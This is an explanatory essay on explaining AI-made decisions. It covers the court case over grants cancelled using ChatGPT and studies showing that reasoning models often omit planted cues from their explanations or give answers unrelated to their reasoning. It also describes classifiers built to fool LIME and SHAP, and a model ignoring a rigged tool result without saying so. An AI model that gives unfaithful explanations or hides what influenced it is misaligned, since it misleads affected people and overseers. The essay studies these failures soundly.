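| Information for a challenge | An address for "only urgent questions" | The criteria, and the names of the people who applied them |

The government had the same defence as the council on awareness, because the grantees never interacted with ChatGPT. But the words "where feasible and useful" would not have excused it from giving an explanation. Explaining was feasible because Fox's spreadsheet had a column of rationales, and a mail merge could have put one in each letter. It would also have been useful. If the researchers working on the Moses texts had read the line about Jewish thought in April 2025, they could have raised religious discrimination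 at once, even without knowing whether the rationale described how the model reached its answer.

The grants without a DEI label, however, were cancelled because of the date they were awarded. A grantee might have received ChatGPT's rationale showing that the project had nothing to do with DEI and still not have known why the money had gone. The OECD's change from "outcome" to "output" therefore has a practical effect, because even a complete explanation of the output would not have explained the outcome to these grantees.

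### How the evidence came out

Two groups sued in May 2025. One was made up of ACLS and the national associations of historians and of language and literature scholars. The other was made up of the Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, and seven individual grantees. The court combined the two cases.

When McMahon made a preliminary ruling in July 2025, she had no evidence about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's part in the cancellations. She still found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing a violation of free speech, and barred the agency from giving their grant money to anyone else. She was not persuaded at that point that DOGE had acted without legal authority. The plaintiffs added their claim of discrimination based on race, religion and sex only in 2026.

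The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision. They contained nothing about who had selected the grants or how, or about the keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to supply the rest. Under American administrative law, a court reviews an agency's decision on the basis of everything the decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly". The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and another senior official under oath in depositions.

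The disclosed spreadsheets contained the prompt and ChatGPT's answers. The emails showed that McDonald had treated the decision as DOGE's. In the depositions, Fox and Cavanaugh explained what they had and had not read, and Fox endorsed particular rationales. On this evidence, the claim about DOGE's authority, which had failed in July, succeeded, as did the new discrimination claim. Disclosure therefore made a difference, although the free speech claim had looked strong without it.

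The plaintiffs were fortunate that Fox had kept the descriptions and the answers side by side, which is most of the record that the OECD's duty of traceability would require. The opinion does not identify the version of ChatGPT, so an outsider could not repeat his procedure exactly from the opinion alone. Officials had also used the messaging app Signal, with messages set to delete automatically. McMahon declined to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages, but in a closer case a missing message or prompt could decide the result.

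### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds. DOGE had exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*), because Congress gave authority over the grants to the agency's chair, not to DOGE. The cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had penalised grantees for views it associated with DEI and for their supposed association with the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because the government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel.

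None of these grounds depends on how a language model works. The first concerns who made the decision, and would still apply if Fox had picked grants by hand. For the third, ChatGPT's rationales were important evidence, but so was Fox's list of search terms, which anyone can understand. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* points out that DOGE staff ran no similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

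The accuracy of ChatGPT's answers was also irrelevant. The government argued that the court would have to examine each grant to see whether the DEI label was right, which would have prevented the Authors Guild plaintiffs from suing on behalf of all grantees. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong, but replied, "It did not matter whether the characterization was correct." The label had led to cancellation either way, and cancelling a grant for its viewpoint was unlawful even if ChatGPT had identified the viewpoint correctly. She could therefore decide more than a thousand cases at once, without requiring grantees such as the whaling museum, which had a grant for its skeleton, to prove that they had been mislabelled.

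The government's lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and Fox had described its answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected the argument, comparing it to that of a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for the invented cases in a brief. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and used the answers to justify the cancellations. Neither Fox nor the government could name one case in which he had reviewed a rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that AI classifications the government adopts in its official actions are its own.

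Under the ruling, an official is responsible for an unlawful reason he adopts from a model, so having checked the model's suggestions and rejected some of them would be little defence. The ruling doesn't settle how much checking turns a model's suggestion into a person's own judgement, because Fox did no meaningful checking.

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices, barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same or similar grounds, and required it to inform every affected grantee of the ruling. She did not order it to pay. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, she had also declined to order payment in July 2025 because she believed that such an order had to come from the Court of Federal Claims, a separate court for money claims against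 the government. Grantees who won before her could therefore still have to seek the money in that court.

She also left undecided the Authors Guild's claim that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. That is the natural complaint against a process that produced twenty-word rationales and left applications unread. But recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear such a claim about grants, and the plaintiffs did not need it to win. The ruling is therefore a precedent about discrimination, free speech and legal authority, and it leaves open whether an agency with a lawful purpose may rely on a language model's unexplained answer.

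The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center. Courts in other grant cases have ruled similarly on the law and the money. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that cancelling research grants over their perceived connection with DEI violated the First Amendment, the National Law Review reports. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled against the administration's mass freeze of environmental and infrastructure grants, but said that agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, 2026).

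### Who could use this route

The plaintiffs had resources that most affected people lack. ACLS has 81 member organisations, and the language and literature association has more than 20,000 members. William Goldstein, one of the individual plaintiffs, was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer and had yet to receive $10,000 of his grant. Suing alone for that sum would have made little sense, and the hardship applicant, with £600 at stake, would have had even less reason to sue.

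The class action partly solves this problem, because the ruling also protects grantees who never sued. It worked because DOGE had treated everyone the same way within a few days. If an office refused applicants one at a time but used a single prompt for all the refusals, those applicants might also be able to show that they were treated alike. They would first have to discover that the prompt existed and find one another.

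Litigation was also slow. The ruling came a year and six days after the first complaint. Kadetsky's grant had required her to take a year's leave from her university, and the grant period ended on 30 April 2026, a week before she won.

The case was unusually easy to prove because the government had written an unlawful criterion into the prompt and Fox defended that criterion under oath. If the agency had instead asked a model to find grantees who had failed to file their financial reports, which is a lawful check, and the model had wrongly listed Kadetsky, she would have had no free speech claim. The model's accuracy would then have mattered a great deal, and to overturn the decision she would have needed to know which report the model had counted as missing.

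## Experiments on whether a model's own explanation is true

The easiest way for a deployer to explain a language model's output is to ask the model. The council official could type "Why did you recommend refusal?" and paste the reply into the letter, or copy the reason that came with the recommendation, as a US official did with ChatGPT's rationales for cancelling grants. Both are self-explanations, a model's own written accounts of why it gave an output. Researchers test self-explanations by planting something in the prompt that changes the output, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In experiments published in 2026, explanations often omitted the planted influence, though how often depended on the influence, the task and the method of counting.

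### The planted-cue test

A researcher gives the model a question and records the answer. The researcher then adds a cue, which is a piece of text that favours a particular wrong answer, and runs the question again. If the answer switches to the one that the cue favours, the researcher treats the cue as the cause and checks whether the explanation acknowledges it. The result is a rate:

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the cue changed the answer and the explanation acknowledged the cue}}{\text{all cases where the cue changed the answer}}$$

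For example, a tester takes 30 letters for which the council's model recommends a grant, and adds to each the line "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse this one." The model now recommends refusing 10 of them. Its explanation mentions the colleague in 4 of the 10 and gives only reasons such as savings or family support in the other 6, so the faithfulness rate is 40%. The 20 letters that the model still approves don't count, because an explanation isn't misleading if it leaves out a remark that made no difference.

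Some of the 10 might have switched without the cue, since a model can give different answers to identical letters. Researchers reduce this problem by fixing the model's settings or testing many cases. Even then, a high rate shows only that explanations report this particular cue. A model could mention every colleague's remark and still omit that an applicant's spelling influenced its answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers, although the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in its chain of thought in 25% of the relevant cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

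### Twelve open-weight models

Young extended Anthropic's test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, from developers including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Nvidia. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a cue and once with each of six cues. One cue only reordered the options and rarely had any effect. The other five added text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning gave the cue as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

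Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Newer models did better in the two families where Young could compare generations, with DeepSeek rising from 74.8% to 89.9% and Qwen from 56.3% to 68.3%. The type of cue also made a large difference. The table gives the rates as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and by a looser method applied to the same texts.

| Cue | Claim added to the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Looser method |
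|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt give this option as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading system | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Stolen answer key | Unauthorised access to the key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

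Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, such as the use of a stolen key, and discourage them from saying that they gave an answer out of deference to someone else, but the experiment did not test this. Another study that Young cites found an even sharper contrast on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

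In a grants office, almost every case file contains earlier decisions and senior colleagues' opinions, while stolen answer keys are rare. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the model's reasoning was least likely to acknowledge these first two kinds of influence. But the earlier answer changed the model's choice in only about 11% of runs, compared with 34% for the professor and 54% for the stolen key.

### What counts as acknowledging a cue

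Researchers use software to judge the texts because there are thousands of them, and the choice of software changes the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" rated 74.4% of the 10,276 cases as faithful. The looser method in the table adds a vote by three language models on the cases where the search found nothing, which raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7% of the same texts as faithful.

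The methods' results differed most on texts involving expert opinion. In a typical disputed text, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The phrase search passes the text because it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 fails it because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor's view as incidental.

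Young regards both readings as defensible. The strict reading seems the better test of whether the explanation is true, since the model had chosen a different answer before the professor was mentioned. The loose reading is a fair measure of whether the text gives an affected person something to follow up, which also matters to her. If the record of the grant decision read "A senior colleague favours refusal, and my own analysis agrees", it might misstate the colleague's importance, but the applicant would know to ask about him.

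The choice of method can also change how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the looser method, with 98.9%, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% on the same two methods, against 39% in Anthropic's study, which also used less explicit cues. Nobody labelled these cases by hand, so it is unclear which method was most accurate. A supplier that advertised its model as "95% faithful" would tell the council very little unless it also described the cues and the judge.

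### From the reasoning to the answer

All these rates describe the reasoning text, which an affected person is unlikely to see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines how much of the reasoning reaches the reader by searching the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the cue. The search covered 10,506 cases in which a model had followed the cue to a wrong answer.

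| Where the cue words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The answers alone contained a trace of the cue in about a third of the cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with cue words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-R1 much more often mentioned the cue in the answer as well as in the reasoning.

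The 55.4% is not the share of false explanations, because some of the omissions were answers with no explanation. In the sample of cases Young read, most omissions by the models with the widest gaps were single-letter answers such as "C". But an office that makes decisions about people would ask for an explanation, and some models gave one unrelated to their reasoning.

One question concerned catheters in patients with diabetes. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. The model then chose D, the option the cue favoured. Its stated justification was that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter, but this theory appeared nowhere in the reasoning. A patient who received that answer would have had a specific, confident medical explanation and could have spent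 a long time disputing its claim about urine.

Young hypothesizes that training produces the gap. Developers commonly reward a model for a correct final answer, and that reward does not require the answer to match the reasoning before it.

Some developers show users only a summary of the reasoning text, or none of it. Young excluded commercial models such as Claude and Gemini from the study partly because their developers process this text to varying degrees before releasing it. A council that bought such a model might therefore be unable to give the applicant the full reasoning text.

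### Asking a commercial model afterwards

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Mehta asked each model to think step by step about a multiple-choice question that contained a misleading cue. The models mentioned the cue in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2, 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

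These figures measure something different from Young's, which look far better. Mehta counted every trial, including those where the model ignored the cue and answered correctly. In one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained what GDP stands for and did not mention a tag that marked a wrong option as verified, but the tag had not affected its answer.

Asking a follow-up question, as Mehta did, is closer to what a council official might do. After each response, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. In 99.4% of trials, the models said they had noticed hints. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out of their explanations, but the replies can't establish that. The models could still see the prompt when they were asked, so they could have found the hint then, whether or not it had played any part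 in their earlier response. The study's figures also conflict. It counts 317 trials in which a model followed the hint, did not mention it and then denied noticing it, but its percentages allow for only about 33 denials.

In another experiment, Mehta told the models to check each question for hints and report any they found, but planted none. By Mehta's count, the models still reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials. The true figure may be much lower. Mehta counted reports using keywords that included "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" would apparently have counted as one. Mehta did not check the counts by hand.

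When the prompt included the instruction to report hints, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of answers that followed the misleading hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The two groups of trials did not use matched questions, which could account for part of the difference. A council that added "declare anything that influenced you" to its prompt would still need to check whether the model's recommendations got worse.

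### Hiring, loans and university admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on decisions about people, which are very different from exam questions. It covered seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and used 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The researchers had a language model write two versions of an application that differed only in one attribute, such as the applicant's first name, religion or tone of writing. They called an attribute's influence unverbalised if the attribute shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision differed.

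Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring without citing gender as a reason, and five did so in lending. Most of the effects were between two and six percentage points. All the unstated effects of gender and ethnicity favoured women and minorities, although the researchers warn that other differences between the paired versions may have affected the direction of these effects. Two of Google's Gemma models were also influenced by writing style alone. Their loan approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when the application had a formal tone. The hardship applicant, who wrote her own letter, could lose out this way without knowing it.

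In one example of such an omission, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about religion. It rejected one, calling the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. The rejected applicant might have spent a year paying off debt before reapplying, although the same debt had not prevented the approval of an otherwise identical application.

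Across all 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved the versions with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the two versions in a pair got different decisions, its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses. This is weaker evidence of false explanations than it appears, because many of those differences were probably random. The reported size and significance of the effect imply that roughly 350 pairs had different decisions, with about 220 favouring the minority religion and 130 going the other way. Where religion made no difference, reasoning that leaves it out is accurate on that point. The experiment shows convincingly that religion affected the model's decisions overall, but it can't show which applicants' explanations were false.

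Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, discussed applicants' backgrounds in its reasoning far more often than the other six models, which made it appear the most open. In lending, it often mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant, and the researchers' software counted this as citing the attribute. If the attribute had affected the decision, the dismissal would be false, and an applicant who read it would be less likely to complain about discrimination than one who read nothing on the subject.

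### Where the influence comes from, and how hard the task is

In most of these tests, the cue was part of the question. A model used in an office may instead encounter it in emails or case notes that it retrieves with a software tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared the two situations in 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for advice on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and planted evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned, and was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

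Among the answers that followed the user's leanings, the researchers then counted how many had reasoning that stated an intention to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the share was lower when the evidence of the user's preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and lower when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the shares for the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce this gap.

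The experiment was about advice that pleases the person asking, so it doesn't directly show what happens in decisions about someone else. But an official's old emails complaining about applicants with family nearby are the kind of material the researchers planted, and an applicant can't know that the model retrieved them.

Task difficulty probably matters as well. Pan and colleagues report that the number of layers limits how many steps of inference a model can take without writing anything. In longer problems, the model can use its written steps as a kind of memory, so the text helps produce the answer. Writing out the reasoning helps most in mathematics and logic and makes little difference to many questions of knowledge. A recommendation on a one-page letter may need so few steps that the model could produce it without the reasoning text, in which case the text is more likely to play no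 part in the decision.

A different test asks the model for the answer without any reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried this on 100 school mathematics problems and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed without it. GPT-5.2 scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27%. But an unchanged answer is poor evidence that the explanation was false, because the model might have gone through the same steps internally. The measure also seems unstable, since Claude's score rose to 89% when Mehta generated five reasoning texts per problem instead of one, even though each text was produced the same way.

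### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful by these tests. *Lie to Me* explains that a text can be useful without mirroring everything that happened inside the model, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour a reader wants to detect. Young's results support this, since cue words appeared in the reasoning in almost 88% of the cases where a model had followed the cue. An ombudsman with the council's full records would have a good chance of spotting the colleague's remark.

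This helps an investigator looking for anything suspicious more than it helps an applicant who needs the reason for one refusal. A long chain of thought might mention the colleague, the brother, the rent and the children without showing which of them determined the outcome.

*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though according to Young it tested only one type of cue on one set of questions. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage in lending. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the same number of unverbalised influences as a counterpart without reasoning training, although the influences differed. The benefit may therefore not extend from exam questions to decisions about people.

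A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning depended on the earlier steps that logically support it, and how much it depended on other parts of the text. The paper's measure of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to wrong answers. If the same holds for grant decisions, a justified refusal can come with a false explanation, so an applicant who shows that the explanation is false has not yet shown that she should get the grant.

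### A challenge aimed at the wrong target

An appeal can introduce the influence that Young's models were least likely to acknowledge. If the official reruns the model on the applicant's letter and the whole case file, the prompt will include the first refusal, which resembles the earlier-answer cue. The model might follow it and again write that she has access to other support. She would then gather bank statements and a letter from her brother to disprove a point that had not decided her case. She needed to object instead that the official should have left the first refusal out of the prompt.

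Her evidence might still help if a person reviews the decision. An official who sees that the only stated reason is wrong may approve the grant, and a court can hold a public body to a reason the body adopted from a model, regardless of what produced the model's output. Her evidence is less likely to help if the office only runs the model again.

If she obtains the reasoning text and it mentions the first refusal, she has something specific to challenge. She can't conclude that the refusal played no part just because the text doesn't mention it. To find out, someone has to run the case several times with the refusal in the file and several times without it. This test doesn't rely on the model's own account.

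## Tools that explain a model's output from outside

Attribution means giving each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. A simple form of it is running a case with and without one document. Counterfactual explanations state what small change to the input would have changed the output. Other tools read the numbers inside a model while it runs. A council that rents its model can run attribution tests and look for counterfactuals itself, though it can easily misread the results. Reading the numbers inside a model requires its weights, and researchers have mostly done it in laboratories.

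### Dividing responsibility between two statements

Suppose the council now runs each letter many times and refuses the grant if the refusal score, the share of runs that recommend refusal, is at least 60%. An official wants to know how much two statements in the woman's letter contributed to her score. Statement A is "My brother has lent me £400." Statement B is "My employer cut my hours in March," which might count against her because it implies that she still has a wage. The official tests four versions of the letter that differ only in these statements.

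| Version of the letter | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither statement | 0.30 | Grant |
| A only | 0.50 | Grant |
| B only | 0.40 | Grant |
| Both statements | 0.90 | Refusal |

Together the statements raise the score by 0.60, but it isn't obvious how to divide this between them. Adding A raises the score by 0.20 if B is absent and by 0.50 if B is present. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. His method takes every order in which the parts could be added and averages what each part contributes. The share of part *i* is

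$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* parts, *S* is any group of parts that doesn't include *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the letter contains only the parts in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in *S* come before *i*. With two statements there are only two orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

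$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90-0.40) = 0.35$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.90-0.50) = 0.25$$

The shares add up to 0.60, the full rise in the score. The official might write to the woman that her brother's loan was the main factor and accounted for 58% of the rise. Subtracting B's share from the full score leaves 0.65, which is still above the threshold, so he might add that her working hours made no difference to the result.

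He would be wrong, because the letter without B scores 0.50 and gets the grant. Removing either statement reverses the refusal. A alone adds 0.20, B alone adds 0.10, and together they add another 0.30. Shapley's formula splits that 0.30 equally between A and B, so their shares don't show that it came from the combination. The woman would put all her effort into disputing the loan, although correcting the model's reading of her hours might have been enough.

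LIME, a tool that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides responsibility differently. It makes many copies of a text with random parts removed, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple formula that adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each part. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. If the four versions of the letter count equally, LIME's formula gives the same shares as Shapley's. As the version with neither statement loses weight, the shares rise towards 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. The user chooses the weighting, so two offices could run LIME on the same letter and model and report different figures.

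Anyone who can submit text and read the result can use either method. The main cost is the number of runs. The official would need about 200 runs each of the A-only and B-only versions to be reasonably confident that the difference between 0.50 and 0.40 wasn't chance. If each run cost a penny, 200 runs of each of the four versions would cost £8. But a letter of 12 sentences has 4,096 combinations of sentences, and running each one 200 times would cost over £8,000 to explain the refusal of a £600 grant. In practice, software tests only a sample of the combinations, which gives a less precise answer.

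### When the test changes the meaning of the letter

A tester can change one box on a form and leave the others alone, but sentences in a letter depend on one another. If the woman's next sentence is "I have to repay him by June," deleting the sentence about the loan leaves a debt to an unidentified man. The score might then change because the letter has become confusing. Replacing the sentence with "[removed]" could also affect the score, because the letter would then contain a redaction.

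Rewording raises a different problem, because the result depends on the replacement. "My brother has not lent me money" adds that she has no help from him, which may favour her more than not mentioning a loan. "A friend has lent me £400" keeps the debt and changes only the lender. Deletion tests whether mentioning the loan mattered, while changing the lender tests whether the family connection did. An explanation that gives the loan a share of 0.35 is therefore incomplete unless the council also says what it replaced the loan with.

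Deleting one sentence at a time can completely miss the influence of a repeated fact. If the letter mentions the loan twice, deleting either mention may leave the refusal in place, and the official would conclude that the loan was irrelevant. He would have to delete both mentions together to see whether the loan mattered.

A supplier could also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated when given real records but not when given the artificial ones that explanation tools generate. Explanations from LIME and from SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, could then hide the discrimination. Even if the council's supplier is honest, these tools measure how the model responds to altered letters, which may differ from how it responds to the applicant's real one.

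Someone with the model's weights can calculate how much a tiny change in each token's numbers would alter the score for "refuse", without deleting anything. This takes about as much computing as a few ordinary runs. But no actual word corresponds to such a tiny change, so the calculation doesn't show what would have happened if the woman had left the sentence out.

### Counterfactual explanations

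Instead of dividing up responsibility, a counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the result. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations as a way to inform people without opening the model. For a letter *x* and a system *f* that turns letters into results, the task is to find

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(z) = \text{grant}$$

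where *d* measures how much an altered letter *z* differs from the original. In plain terms, the search looks for the smallest edit that would have brought the grant.

In the two-statement example, the council could give the woman either of two equally simple answers. It could tell her that she would have received the grant if her letter had not mentioned the loan, or that she would have received it if the letter had not mentioned her reduced hours. Both answers are true, and together they correct the impression left by the shares of 0.35 and 0.25. Herrera counts "contrastivity", the ability to show why a model chose one result over another, among four core dimensions of explainability.

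A counterfactual search needs the same access as attribution but can take far fewer queries. For a letter of 12 sentences, the official can delete each sentence in turn and then each pair, which makes 78 altered letters instead of 4,096. He could also ask the model to suggest an edit that would have changed its recommendation. The suggestion is a self-explanation and may be false, but he can check it by submitting the edited letter.

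The answer depends on what counts as a small change. If *d* counts altered words, the nearest counterfactual might be a more formal greeting, since writing style alone has shifted some models' loan decisions. "You would have received the grant if you had begun with 'Dear Sir or Madam'" is a poor reason for a refusal, but it would give the woman very useful evidence that something irrelevant affected her case. If *d* measures changes in meaning, the greeting still counts as a small change, but the search may miss it because nothing in particular leads the software to try it.

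Often several counterfactuals are true, and a council that sends only one can choose the least embarrassing. It could tell the woman about the edit to her working hours and leave out the greeting, which would mislead her about her case even though the statement was true.

A counterfactual about a letter is also different from one about the applicant's life. The official has shown what would have happened if the applicant had not mentioned her brother's loan. Without the loan itself, she might have owed more rent, and her letter would have been different in other ways too. Advising her to leave the loan out of the letter would amount to telling her to conceal it.

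### Features and circuits inside the model

Even a well-designed deletion test doesn't show how the model used the loan. The model might have counted it as family support or as a sign that the woman manages money badly, and she would need different evidence to answer each. To find out which, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers that a model calculates for each token at each layer.

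Individual numbers in these lists, called neurons, are often hard to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that makes the model more likely to output the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John".

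Most current tools therefore use learned features, which are patterns spread across many neurons. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *h* is the activation, *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a pattern, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of that pattern in this activation. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers name a pattern by reading the texts in which it is strong. For example, one pattern might be strong whenever a text mentions help from relatives.

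A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to write the labels and then scores how well they fit. EleutherAI, a research organisation, notes that sparse autoencoders cannot perfectly reconstruct a model's activations, so an explanation built from features leaves out part of what the model computed.

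Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers moved away from neurons too readily. They examined what each neuron contributes to the output, as well as when it activates, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The finding fits Cammarata's hypothesis about neurons. If it holds up, future tools may not need the second network and its errors.

Researchers use circuit tracing to find out which features mattered in a particular case. The method estimates how strongly features influence one another and the output, and presents the result as a diagram called an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to investigate an odd response from Claude Opus 4.6. A user had asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered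 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number.

The graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model processed the question, before it called the tool. Another feature, for "ends in 92", was active on the tool's result. Both influenced the final answer, the earlier one more strongly. The model had in effect computed its answer in advance and then largely disregarded the tool's result. The woman would want to know if the same thing happened when she sent a statement from her landlord.

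Researchers can't produce such a clear account for most prompts. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the company's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Those were mostly short prompts, and the researchers chose the published examples from the successes. A prompt containing a hardship letter and several pages of council rules would be considerably harder to analyse.

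A council could discover part of this from outside the model. If it changed the tool's result from 492 to 600 and the model still answered 491, the result evidently did not determine the answer. The graph also shows where the answer did come from.

### Translating activations into sentences

An attribution graph is a technical diagram that would mean little to an applicant. The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 produce sentences instead. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the theory that a text allows a good reconstruction only if it carries the right information.

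The researchers measured how closely the rebuilt activations matched the originals as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the tool does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This score doesn't measure whether a tool's texts are true. The tool for Opus 4.6 rebuilt activations less accurately than the tools for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative its texts were, although differences between the models make the comparison uncertain.

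Such a tool could give an applicant a readable explanation, perhaps that the model was "treating the loan as family support". But the tool also invents things. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, the tool's explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The researchers found that statements about general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. If the tool invented a sister, the applicant could catch the error by rereading her own letter, but she could not check a statement about how the model weighed the loan that way.

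The method also takes a lot of computation. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical to use on every token of a long text. An investigator must therefore choose which tokens to examine, and could look only at the sentence about the brother and miss the one about working hours.

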